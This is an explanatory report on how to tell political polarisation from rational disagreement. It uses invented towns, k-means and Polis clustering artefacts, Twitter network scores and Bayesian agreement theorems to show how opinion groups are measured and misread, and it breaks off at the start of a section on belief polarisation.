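# Polarisation or rational disagreement: what separated opinion groups show, and how misperceiving the other side makes discussion hostile

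## What separated opinions, polarisation and rational disagreement mean

Political polarisation is the division of a society into opposed camps. The word covers both the distance between people's opinions and the hostility between the people who hold them. Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers all study it, but under conflicting definitions. Much of the evidence comes from the United States. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) found 1,309 papers on political polarisation that mention a particular country, and half of them mention the United States. Rational disagreement is disagreement that remains even though each side responds properly to the evidence and assumptions it has. Surveys often find opinion groups, which are sets of people whose answers to several questions are more like each other's than like other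 people's. These groups can come from polarisation, rational disagreement or both.

Two invented towns, Aldery and Brackwell, illustrate the difficulty. Each has 10,000 adults and a planned bypass, which 5,000 of them support and 5,000 oppose. A pollster who asks both towns the same twenty questions gets identical tables of results.

In Aldery, supporters of the road can explain the opposing case in terms opponents would accept: the road would cross the water meadow, and the bypass in the next valley became congested within ten years. Opponents can likewise explain the supporters' concern about lorries passing the school gates. In Brackwell, neither side can state the other's argument, because neither believes there is one. Supporters think opponents are protecting the view from their own back windows, and opponents think the contractor has bribed the council.

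The pollster's tables show how opinions are distributed, but not how the townspeople came to hold them or how the two groups regard each other. The last two can also vary independently. Aldery's residents are polite to each other, but half the town may have inherited a view of roads from their parents and never looked at a traffic count. Brackwell's residents may have read every page of the planning documents, weighed them fairly, and misjudged only their neighbours.

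### How opinions are distributed

A 50 to 50 split doesn't fully describe the distribution of opinion, because a vote with two options produces two groups whatever people think. If every supporter in Aldery rated the scheme 6 out of 10 and every opponent rated it 4, a referendum would have the same result as if every supporter rated it 10 and every opponent 0. The political scientist Morris Fiorina made this point about American elections, saying that Americans are "closely divided, but we are not deeply divided". Abramowitz and Saunders (2008) quote this line in *Is Polarization a Myth* in order to dispute it.

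In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguished nine meanings that researchers give to "polarisation". Each describes how opinions are spread along a single scale.

| Sense | Polarisation in this sense is greater when |
|---|---|
| Spread | the most extreme opinions at either end lie further apart |
| Dispersion | people lie further, on average, from the mean opinion |
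| Coverage | people occupy less of the range of possible opinions |
| Regionalisation | more empty gaps interrupt the range |
| Community fracturing | the population falls into more groups |
| Distinctness | the groups overlap less |
| Group divergence | the groups' average opinions lie further apart |
| Group consensus | members of each group agree more among themselves |
| Size parity | the groups are closer to equal in size |

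Spread, dispersion, coverage and regionalisation describe a whole population. The other five apply only once someone has defined the groups. The groups a researcher identifies from peaks in the distribution of opinions may be very different from groups based on education or region.

For any two of the nine, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters by comparing two imaginary societies. In one, people answer every question at random. In the other, half the people slightly agree with every statement and half slightly disagree. On a five-point scale, variance, the usual measure of dispersion, is 2 for the random answers but only 1 for the two consistent camps, whose answers are 2s and 4s in equal numbers.

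According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), most researchers agree that polarisation on a bounded scale is highest when two equal groups, each in full internal agreement, sit at opposite ends. Real societies fall between the extremes, where different measures of polarisation give different results.

Young and colleagues combine three of the nine senses. They use an algorithm to split survey respondents into two clusters, then measure the distance between the clusters' average positions, the scatter inside each cluster and how similar the clusters are in size. In American election surveys covering 14 issues, the distance grew from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effectively all of this growth came between 2008 and 2020. Scatter and relative size barely changed.

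That result concerns people moving apart over time, whereas a single survey can only show how far apart they are at one moment. Bramson and colleagues point out that "polarisation" can mean either the process or the state, so a society can be polarising while still fairly united, or be deeply split without having moved for decades. Groups can also move apart while moving in the same direction. On seven of the 14 American issues, both clusters moved the same way at different speeds, mostly to the left, with the left-leaning cluster moving further.

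Issue alignment is different because it concerns several questions at once. Suppose Aldery also splits in half over a new swimming pool. If views on the pool are unrelated to views on the road, road supporters and road opponents have the same average view of the pool. Now suppose every road supporter comes to support the pool and every road opponent comes to oppose it. Both questions still split 50 to 50, but the town now has two camps that disagree on both. The average distance between the camps, as Young and colleagues measure it, has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

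Disagreement and alignment do not always go together across countries. *Disentangling the Three Facets of Mass Ideological Polarization* (Guo, Peng and Yang, 2026) measured both in 78 societies. Ethiopia had the most disagreement on individual questions, while Canada and Great Britain had the most alignment, the tendency of one opinion to predict another. Societies with more disagreement had somewhat less alignment, but the link vanished after controlling for economic and social development, so it is safe to conclude only that neither predicts the other. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) correlated people's social views with their economic views in 96 countries. The median correlation was 0.01. The United States, which supplies half of the research, had the highest correlation, 0.54, so it is a poor guide to other countries on this point.

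### How the groups regard each other

None of the nine senses distinguishes Aldery from Brackwell, because all nine describe opinions about the road, and the towns differ in their opinions about people. This difference is usually called affective polarisation, which means dislike and distrust between opinion groups or parties, however close or far apart their views are.

Ideological distance and hostility between parties can occur separately. Falkenberg and colleagues cite the Netherlands as a country with marked ideological distance and little hostility, and Serbia and Montenegro as countries with severe hostility although the main parties are largely moderate. The Dutch case is clearer, because citizens can disagree even where parties are moderate, and Guo and colleagues rank Montenegro fifth of their 78 societies for disagreement among citizens. Falkenberg and colleagues also review survey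 evidence from 53 countries, in which high affective polarisation went together with democratic backsliding but high ideological polarisation did not. This correlation does not show which comes first.

Later typologies add senses that concern perception. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) lists more than ten types, two of which fit Brackwell closely. In false polarisation, people think the groups differ more than they do. In interpretative polarisation, each camp treats the other's way of describing an issue as unfounded or illegitimate. A town can have both without anyone's opinion of the road changing.

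### What responding rationally to evidence means

How people came to hold their opinions is the hardest of the three matters to observe, and it needs some standard of good reasoning. Probability theory supplies a simple one. A person begins with a prior, which is how probable they think a claim is before seeing a new piece of evidence. Then the evidence arrives, and the person asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule turns the two into an updated belief:

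updated odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

For example, two residents of Aldery might disagree about whether a bypass would keep traffic out of the high street for good. Ruth grew up beside a bypass that worked and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Tom grew up beside one that filled with traffic and puts it at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that a neighbouring town's high street is still quiet five years after its bypass opened. Both think this news is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so Ruth's probability rises to 92% (odds of 12 to 1) and Tom's to 43% (odds of 3 to 4).

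Both have moved in the same direction by the same factor, and neither has made a mistake, but they are still on opposite sides of the question. A second, independent report of the same strength would take them to 97% and 69%, so evidence that they interpret the same way eventually brings them together. Careful reasoners can also end up further apart, for instance when they disagree about what a piece of evidence shows. They might also agree completely about traffic and still vote differently because Tom cares more about the meadow, a difference that no traffic count can settle.

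The rule doesn't specify where priors should come from, which weakens it as a standard. Someone who starts at exactly 0% or 100% can follow it correctly and never move, whatever they learn. So "each side responds properly" has to mean more than getting the sums right. Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, requires both coherent beliefs and responsiveness to evidence; people who ignore contrary evidence, or discount it because it is contrary, fail the test. The test is hard to apply from outside. If a Brackwell supporter rejects a traffic count because an opponent collected it, that looks like a failure to respond to evidence, but it would be sensible if opponents really had been faking counts. How people regard the other side therefore affects which evidence they can reasonably accept, and a false belief about opponents can spoil otherwise careful reasoning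 about the road.

### From "two camps" to "polarised"

People often infer from the existence of two camps that a society is polarised, in the sense that something has gone wrong with it. They reason that people in the same town can read the same documents and talk to each other, so if reasons drove their opinions, those opinions would either converge or scatter across the scale. On this view, a gap between two clusters of opinion probably comes from something other than reasons, such as loyalty, propaganda or a refusal to listen.

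Inferring that camps dislike each other because their opinions lie far apart is appealing partly because the word "polarisation" suggests antagonism as well as distance. Hedges (2026), in *Defining Polarisation*, remarks that it brings to mind magnets and the ends of the earth. People also tend to think in categories and to simplify, which *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (Mahir, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists among the tendencies that make divisions look larger than they are. Falkenberg and colleagues report that ideological and affective polarisation broadly correlate across countries, so someone who knows only that a country's opinions lie far apart will do better than chance by guessing that its camps dislike each other. But this guess uses data on the first matter, distance between opinions, to infer the third, dislike, and skips the second.

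Researchers also dispute the starting observation. Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, uses a stricter test, under which a polarised public has most people in the tails and few in the middle, and argues that the American public does not meet it. In *Q+A*, Fiorina told Kliment that moderates are still the largest group, at about 40%. On this view, the membership of the parties has changed, which Fiorina calls party sorting. About a quarter of Democrats called themselves liberal in 1976, and two thirds do now. Young and colleagues avoid that complication because their clusters ignore party labels, and they still find the public moving apart. Part of the conflict, though, comes from measuring different things. Fiorina grants that an index combining several issues will show rising polarisation, but attributes this to more consistent opinions, with no growth in extreme ones. Clusters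 drawn across 14 issues will pick up the same consistency.

Kopecky defines issue polarisation as groups becoming more cohesive internally and moving further from each other. The definition doesn't depend on how well the members reason, and Kopecky's simulated debaters drift apart while following rules of good argument. By this definition, rival schools of geologists have polarised, and so have empiricists and rationalists in philosophy. Aldery is also polarised if its camps have moved apart, but that alone doesn't show that anything is wrong there.

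Others define polarisation as a fault. Hedges distinguishes it from strong disagreement by six overlapping marks, including refusing dialogue and treating opponents as enemies. Bruns, Esau and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Diagnosing Destructive Polarisation in Public Discourse*. They argue that clear differences between positions can be productive because they give citizens a choice, and that polarisation becomes destructive when a side gives up on engaging with its opponents. By Hedges's marks, only Brackwell is polarised, and the pollster's tables could not have shown this. The inference from two camps owes much of its force to using "polarisation" in Kopecky's sense in the premise and in Hedges's sense in the conclusion.

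From here on, this report uses narrower terms instead of "polarisation" on its own. *Separation* is the distance between opinion groups relative to the spread of opinion within each. *Issue polarisation* means that opinions on a question are moving, or have moved, towards opposed positions, whether or not anyone has reasoned badly. *Issue alignment* and *affective polarisation* keep the meanings given above. A *polarised discussion* is an exchange in which participants misstate their opponents' views, attribute bad motives to them or deny their standing to disagree. Aldery may therefore show both issue polarisation and rational disagreement. Brackwell has affective polarisation, and its discussions of the bypass are polarised, even if every resident has reasoned impeccably about the traffic.

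## How opinion groups are found in data, and when they are artefacts

Finding opinion groups across all twenty of the pollster's questions is harder than counting the two sides of a single vote, because someone has to decide what counts as a group. Researchers usually leave this decision to a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers. Such algorithms return groups from almost any data, even when opinions are spread evenly from one end to the other.

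### How Polis finds groups

Polis is an open-source web platform for deliberation among very large numbers of people (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Governments in Taiwan, Finland and Austria have used it. Each participant sees one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Four residents of Aldery might produce this one:

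| | Lorries endanger the schoolchildren | The meadow matters more than the road | Traffic would soon fill the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Tom | pass | agree | agree |
| Anna | agree | (no vote) | disagree |
| Joe | agree | agree | (no vote) |

Polis turns the votes into numbers, here 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. Tom and Joe agreed with the statement about the meadow and Ruth disagreed, so Anna's blank becomes +0.33, a mild agreement, even though she voted exactly as Ruth did on the other two statements.

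Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the records of 119 Polis conversations. In the open-ended ones, where new statements keep arriving, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available. Most of a typical row in the vote table for such a conversation therefore consists of averages filled in for missing votes.

Next, principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. With 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's data, each participant is a point in a space with 128 dimensions. The analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. If residents who put the meadow first also tend to expect the bypass to fill up, the main direction will run from people who accept both statements to people who reject both. Each participant's positions along the two directions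 give them a place on a flat map, which leaves out disagreements that fit neither direction.

Polis then groups the points with k-means, where k is the number of groups. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

To choose k, Polis compares the results for several values using the silhouette score. For each participant, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of their own group, and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

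silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

A participant deep inside a compact group that is far from the others has a silhouette score close to 1, and one on the border between groups scores about 0. Polis considers two to five groups and looks for a number, k, with a high average score, using a smoothing rule to keep k from jumping as votes come in. It never considers a single group, which the silhouette could not assess anyway because the score requires another group for comparison.

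### Two groups where there is no gap

In a third imaginary town, Corley, the 10,000 adults' opinions of a bypass are spread evenly from 0 (completely opposed) to 1 (completely in favour). When set to find two groups, k-means puts their centres at 0.25 and 0.75 and the boundary between them at 0.5. Residents at 0.49 and 0.51 therefore fall into different groups although they practically agree.

The usual measures of quality make this division look good. Opinion in the whole town has a variance of 1/12. Each group covers half the range, so its variance is a quarter of that, 1/48, and the grouping "explains" 75% of the variance. For a resident at position x in the lower group, the silhouette distances are:

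a = x² + (0.5 − x)²

b = 0.75 − x

The resident at 0 has a silhouette score of 0.67, the one at 0.25 scores 0.75 and the one at 0.5 scores 0. With two groups, the town's average is about 0.63, and by textbook rules of thumb anything above 0.5 is reasonable evidence of structure. Dividing the town into three groups would give an average of about 0.59, and four would give about 0.57. A program that uses the silhouette score to choose a number of groups from two to five will therefore report that Corley has two.

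Explained variance is no better a guide, because it rises with every extra group, reaching 89% with three. Even a bell-shaped distribution, with most people in the middle, yields 64% when k-means splits it into two groups.

Both scores rise when there is a real gap. If everyone in Corley held an opinion below 0.2 or above 0.8, again spread evenly, two groups would explain 98% of the variance and have an average silhouette of about 0.92. But a town with evenly spread opinions and no camps would still average about 0.63, so a silhouette that looks respectable may not indicate separate groups.

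### What else shapes the groups in Polis

Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 (about three quarters) were reported as having two. Some of these may be one group split in two, as with Corley. We can't tell from the reports, because one group was not a possible result.

The order in which votes arrive also affects the groups Polis finds, because it recalculates them while a conversation is running and starts each calculation from the previous result. The data that organisers can download contain only the final state, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from them. Applying Polis's own range of candidate group counts to the final votes, without the history, gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Repeated runs from different random starts agreed almost every time, so chance in the algorithm's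 starting point does not explain the differences. Gelauff argues that organisers should run their own analysis once voting has closed, but does not claim that the recalculated groups are more correct.

The software also influences which votes exist. Polis more often shows statements that are popular, and statements far from the centre of the map, which are the ones that divide the groups. At equal distance from the centre, a statement that ten people have all accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that ten people have all rejected. Votes therefore collect on statements that fit the division already on the map, and the next map is drawn from those votes. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements the same weight.

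In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Grossi raises technical and democratic objections to how Polis finds opinion groups. Filling in missing votes with averages attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. K-means minimises total distance, so it can leave some participants in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Grossi suggests clustering methods with explicit fairness conditions as an alternative, but does not test them on Polis data. Grossi also argues, about large language models, that a computation can't be justified to people if nobody can replicate it. The groups that Gelauff failed to reproduce have the same problem.

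The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, concedes on its explanatory page *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups and that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find. The project keeps k-means because it is predictable and easy to interpret. That is a fair defence for a tool meant to help participants see where others stand and find statements that everyone can accept, since a rough division is enough for that. It is weaker when facilitators, journalists and researchers lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, as Gelauff reports they routinely do.

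### Measuring polarisation with k-means

The measure of issue polarisation that Young and colleagues applied to American surveys also uses k-means, with k fixed at two. They want a quantity they can compare across years and countries, so two need not be the true number of clusters. They reduce the answers to 14 questions to three dimensions, find the two clusters, and then use the original answers to calculate the distance between the clusters, the scatter within them and their size parity. Distance and scatter are averages over the 14 questions. Size parity is 1 when the clusters are the same size and falls towards 0 as one comes to include nearly everyone. An 80 to 20 split scores 0.72.

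The grouping is robust to one technical choice. Skipping the reduction to three dimensions gave almost identical scores.

The distance between the American clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.36, almost entirely because the left-leaning cluster moved. The change is most visible on abortion, where the clusters held similar views in 1988 and are now far apart.

A distance of 0.36 does not by itself show a gap between two American camps. If each person gave the same answer to all 14 questions, and these answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across people, as in Corley, the distance would be 0.5. That is higher than the American figure, yet there would be no gap anywhere. If the 14 answers were spread just as evenly but were unrelated to each other, the distance would be roughly 0.1. So Fiorina is right that consistency alone can raise such an index a lot, and the American rise doesn't show that the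 middle has emptied.

The world results cover 247 national samples from 105 countries between 1999 and 2022. They use a different set of 14 questions from the American results, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The average distance between clusters was 0.18 and the average scatter was 0.20, so a typical person's answers lay further from their own cluster's average than the two averages lay from each other. Many of these clusters are probably halves of a single broad spread of opinion.

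Cultural questions, such as whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified, divided the clusters most. Less developed countries tended to have a large conservative cluster and a small liberal one, while more developed countries had clusters of similar size. The distance between clusters and the scatter within them both rose gradually over time. Since more scatter counts against polarisation, Young and colleagues see no clear evidence that polarisation is increasing worldwide. They also point out that k-means assigns everyone to a cluster, including people most of us would say belong to neither side.

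### Retweets and replies give different pictures

Social media users rarely fill in questionnaires, but their retweets and replies can be used to look for groups. A retweet passes someone's post on to the retweeter's own followers. Researchers draw each user as a point, link two points when one user has retweeted or replied to the other, and look for sets of users with many links inside the set and few to the outside.

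Whether a network splits into opinion groups can depend on which interactions are used to link users. Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues (2020), in *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter*, studied German users during the 2019 state election in Saxony and in the aftermath of a violent New Year's Eve in Leipzig. In both cases the retweet network split into two clusters, a larger one around left-wing and green politicians and a smaller one around the right and far right. The network of replies among users in the same debates did not split. The table gives the share of each cluster's replies that went to its own members and to the opposite cluster. The rest went to users in between or users without a known cluster.

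| Replies written by | Event | To own cluster | To opposite cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, left-leaning cluster | Election | 59% | 19% |
| Smaller, right-leaning cluster | Election | 25% | 45% |
| Larger, left-leaning cluster | New Year's Eve | 51% | 23% |
| Smaller, right-leaning cluster | New Year's Eve | 17% | 58% |

People mostly retweet what they agree with but often reply to object, so a retweet network shows who endorses whom, while a reply network shows who addresses whom. As *Measuring COVID-19 Related Media Consumption on Twitter* (2023) recounts, Conover and colleagues found in 2011 that retweets in the United States hardly crossed between left and right, while mentions of other users crossed much more often. The two sides would therefore look much more isolated from each other in retweet data alone than in reply data alone.

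Gaisbauer and colleagues conclude that the right-leaning users were more confrontational. They were certainly more active, since about twice as large a share of them joined the debates. But part of the contrast in the table comes from group size, because a member of a small group has more outsiders to reply to. Only about a fifth of all replies between users with a known cluster went to members of the right-leaning cluster. That cluster's shares of 25% and 17% are close to what it would have produced by replying without regard to camp.

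Group sizes also matter when interpreting American figures. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) examined replies from 2020 and found that about 34% crossed party lines, with hardly any difference between Democrats and Republicans. But its sample had about two Democrats for every Republican. If everyone replied at random, and the original posters had the same mix, about a third of Democrats' replies and two thirds of Republicans' replies would cross party lines. Against that rough baseline, Democrats crossed about as often as chance would predict, and Republicans about half as often as chance would predict.

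Politicians behave differently again. According to *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026), 32% of Republican legislators' replies crossed party lines, compared with 5.6% of Democratic legislators'. A study of ordinary users' retweets in the 2020 election, *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026), also found more cross-party engagement on the right. The rate of contact between the parties depends on the users, type of link and baseline that researchers choose.

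### Scores that stay high when the network is shuffled

Many studies also give a whole network a polarisation score. They build the network, use an algorithm to split it into two groups with as few links as possible between them, and then measure how separate the groups are. One popular measure, Random Walk Controversy, is based on simulated readers who follow links at random. The score is high if readers who start on one side usually end up at that side's most popular accounts. A score of 0 means no polarisation and 1 means the maximum.

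Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested eight polarisation scores on 203 Twitter networks in *Separating Polarization from Noise*. They randomly shuffled each network's links, keeping the number of links each user had, then divided the shuffled network into groups and scored it as they had the original. Shuffling removes any camps, so a good score should fall to about zero. None of the eight did so reliably. A network about a British election debate scored 0.57 on Random Walk Controversy before shuffling and 0.27 after. A Finnish network, built from tweets with the hashtag #translaw, scored 0.68, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.74.

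The cause resembles the one in Corley. Any sparse network has some places where, by chance, few links cross, and an algorithm that searches for the best cut will find them. Accounts with huge numbers of links make the problem worse because they trap a random walk on the side where it began. Sparse networks are normal on Twitter, and users in the networks studied had three links on average. The scores also tend to drop when a network becomes denser, so a campaign that only got people to tweet more could appear to reduce polarisation.

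Salloum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score of the shuffled networks from each network's score. The British debate then gets 0.30 and the Finnish hashtag −0.06, which reverses their order. To test the correction, the researchers read samples of tweets and labelled each network as polarised or not. Subtraction improved how well the scores predicted these labels by 38% to 220%. Afterwards, the simplest scores, which do little more than count links within and between groups, were among the best.

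Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, argue that subtracting the noise estimated from shuffled networks does not fix the polarisation score itself. The corrected score depends on which features of the network the shuffling preserves, and in some artificial networks where the right answer was known, the correction moved scores away from it. Their own score is designed to average zero on random networks. It treats every user as a possible source of information, whereas Random Walk Controversy relies on a few popular accounts.

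That guarantee is limited, because Preti and colleagues assigned the users of their random networks to groups at random, whereas Salloum and colleagues let an algorithm search for the best way to divide users. Modularity, an older score, averaged zero in the random networks of Preti and colleagues but about 0.5 in those of Salloum and colleagues. Most of the false polarisation can therefore come from the search for groups, and applying a better score afterwards won't remove it. On the Finnish networks, where an algorithm did choose the groups, the new score distinguished polarised from unpolarised networks only about as well as Random Walk Controversy.

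Newer work is more cautious about interpreting raw polarisation scores. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) scored monthly networks with both friendly and hostile links. Some of its measures still varied with network size or density, so the paper uses them to track change from month to month, not to show that any one month was more polarised than expected by chance.

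### Checking that a separation is real

Researchers can test groups found in votes and surveys, as in networks, by comparing the real data with data that has no groups, provided they rerun the whole procedure on the comparison data, including the search for groups. It is hard to decide what data without groups should look like. One option is to shuffle each column of a vote table, which keeps every statement's totals but removes the links between one person's votes. If the real data divides into groups more cleanly than the shuffled table, that shows issue alignment but not a gap, because an evenly spread population whose answers all line up would also divide more cleanly. A stricter comparison uses artificial respondents who form a single smooth cloud, with the same correlations between answers as the real ones. If k-means divides the real people no more cleanly than the cloud, the border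 between the groups comes from the algorithm.

It also helps to count how many participants fall at each point along a line through the two group centres. If there are two camps, the count dips in the middle, but the Corley data show no dip.

Real groups should still appear after changes that ought not to matter, such as dropping a few statements, filling in missing responses another way, analysing a random half of the participants, or using a method that lets people belong to no group. Gelauff's recalculation was a test of this kind, and even the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

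Finally, the groups should match evidence that wasn't used to form them. Gaisbauer and colleagues read the tweets of 100 randomly chosen users and found that 96 of them fitted the cluster assigned to them from their retweets. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (2012), a study of the 2010 US midterm elections, found that retweet clusters predicted users' politics correctly 87% of the time.

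A separation can pass all of these tests and still be compatible with either of the two towns. In the study by Salloum and colleagues, the reader who labelled the networks could call one polarised either because its tweets showed an us-versus-them mentality or because they expressed completely opposite views on a political topic. Brackwell would get the label for its hostility and Aldery for its opposite views, so even a score that predicted the labels perfectly could not distinguish the towns. Links between users have the same limitation, because a polite question and an insult each count as one reply. Çetinkaya and colleagues had to analyse the wording of replies to find that those across party lines were more often toxic.

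It is even harder to tell from the clusters how people formed their opinions. A resident who studied the traffic counts for a month and one who copied a neighbour's opinion can have identical rows in the data, and k-means will then put them in the same cluster.

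## How careful reasoners can end up on opposite sides of one question

Suppose the resident who studied the traffic counts for a month has a neighbour who studied them just as carefully and opposes the road. It seems that one of them must have made a mistake, and several results in probability theory seem to support this. Together, these results make the best case for treating any lasting disagreement between informed people as a sign of bad reasoning.

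### The case against lasting disagreement

The best known of these results, by the mathematician Robert Aumann, relies on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now give to a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

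Two people can come to agree without showing each other their evidence. Suppose Ruth and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that the bypass would keep traffic out of the high street for good. Each privately reads a different report, and both know that such reports are three times as likely to reach the right conclusion as the wrong one. Ruth's report is favourable and raises her estimate to 75%, while Tom's is unfavourable and lowers his to 25%. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Ruth knows Tom started at 50%, so she can infer from his 25% that his report was unfavourable. It counts as much as hers in the opposite direction, so she returns to 50%. Tom reasons the same way and also returns to 50%.

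In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion result for people whose priors differ. If two people see the same endless stream of evidence, and neither has ruled out in advance something the other thinks possible, their beliefs about future events must eventually converge (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia 2026, *Change My View?*).

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson use Aumann's theorem to argue that typical disagreements are dishonest. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reprints, they call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", so anyone who wants the truth should use it. Yet people routinely and knowingly disagree. *Are Disagreements Honest?* attributes this to random influences on belief and to priors that favour each person's own reasoning over other people's. People disapprove of such priors in others, so Cowen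 and Hanson conclude that those who disagree typically violate a standard they themselves uphold.

How much of this applies to Aldery depends on the theorems' conditions. Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge of both opinions, which is rare. Most people know that an opponent is "against", but not with what probability, and few would vouch for the opponent's reasoning. Once Ruth suspects that Tom misread his report, she can no longer infer from his 25% what was in it. People also seem to undervalue evidence they have to infer from others. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants had enough information to agree but still disagreed. They discounted information when it reached them through other people's actions, but not when they received it directly.

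The condition of a shared prior is more disputed. Hanson defends it in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, drawing on an earlier paper which argued that people who knowingly hold different priors must also disagree about how those priors came about. If Ruth trusts bypasses because of the one she grew up beside, her trust rests on evidence that she and Tom can pool. If it has no such source, she has to explain why her prior deserves more credit than his. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* questions a different assumption, that rational people know what their common prior is. The usual arguments show at most that they reason from one. Ruth could interpret Tom's number only because she knew his prior.

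Blackwell and Dubins's conditions fail in more ordinary ways, since evidence is limited and people see different parts of it. Their theorem also covers only predictions of future observations, so two people can agree on all of those predictions and still disagree about what explains the observations.

Philosophers debate a two-person version of this problem. Suppose two equally competent engineers study the same traffic model, and one concludes that the bypass has a 70% chance of working while the other says 30%. Freeborn and colleagues sort views on whether the engineers should move towards each other into two camps. In the first, Elga holds that you should give such a person's opinion the same weight as your own, which would bring both engineers to about 50%. Christensen also recommends less confidence, and Feldman thinks the right response is often to suspend judgement. In the second camp,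 Kelly holds that you should go by all your evidence, including the reasons you had before you learned of the disagreement. If the model really supports 70%, the engineer who read it correctly need not go all the way to 50%. Kelly adds that if you have already weighed the evidence behind the other person's judgement, treating the judgement as more evidence may count the same evidence twice.

The dispute is about what the other engineer's 30% is evidence of. It adds little evidence about traffic beyond the model that both of you have read, but it is new evidence, not yet taken into account, that you may have made a mistake. Either way, the argument assumes that the two people accept each other as equals, and in a political dispute people may see as equals only those who agree with them on other questions.

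### When two people trust a source differently

Anna and Ben both give a claim a probability of 0.5. They read reports from one source, which is correct 80% of the time if it is sound and 20% of the time if it is slanted. Anna thinks the source is sound with probability 0.9, and Ben with probability 0.1. They agree about everything else.

The first report is favourable. If the claim is true, Anna thinks the chance of such a report was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the claim is false, she thinks it was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Since she started at 0.5, her confidence in the claim rises to 0.74 by Bayes' rule. Ben's two figures are the other way round, so his confidence falls to 0.26 after the same report. Additional favourable reports push them further apart.

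| Favourable reports so far | Anna's probability for the claim | Ben's probability for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Any number | never above 0.90 | never below 0.10 |

The ceiling exists because a long run of favourable reports has two good explanations. Either the claim is true and the source is sound, or the claim is false and the source is slanted. The reports are equally likely in both cases, so another report doesn't change how likely one explanation is relative to the other. Anna initially thought the first explanation was nine times as likely as the second, and she still does. For the same reason, neither of them learns anything about the source, and after a thousand reports Anna still gives it a 0.9 chance of being sound.

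Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds here but doesn't resolve the disagreement. After three favourable reports, Anna and Ben both put the chance that the next one will be favourable at 0.79. They have agreed about every coming report since the beginning, and they disagree about something else. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, because their priors about the source differ. But if those priors rest on different past dealings with the source, Anna and Ben could tell each other about those dealings and might well converge.

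### The Ford and Kavanaugh hearing

On 27 September 2018, the US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of sexual assault, testified before a Senate committee. Freeborn and colleagues begin their study of persuasion on Reddit with Marist polls taken before the hearing and a few days after it.

| Whom respondents believed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
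| Ford | 32% | 45% |
| Kavanaugh | 26% | 33% |
| Unsure | 42% | 22% |

After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Only 5% of respondents found both witnesses credible. Freeborn and colleagues take this as a case where shared evidence drove opinions apart.

The hearing may be a case of careful reasoners ending up on opposite sides. Many people who had been unsure took opposite sides, just as Anna and Ben did. But the polls aren't enough to show that this is what happened. Among respondents who had an opinion, 55% believed Ford before the hearing and 58% after, so the balance barely changed, and the totals don't show that anyone who already believed one witness became surer. Respondents had also been exposed to days of commentary, and some may have seen nothing else. The party figures were collected only after the hearing, so they don't show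 how much of the gap between the parties was already there. Even a poll that followed the same viewers through the whole week would leave out their reasons, as the pollster's tables do in Aldery and Brackwell.

### Different background assumptions

Psychologists speak of belief polarisation when two people who already disagree see the same evidence and each becomes surer of their own view. Many have treated it as irrational by definition. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp worked out which cases are irrational.

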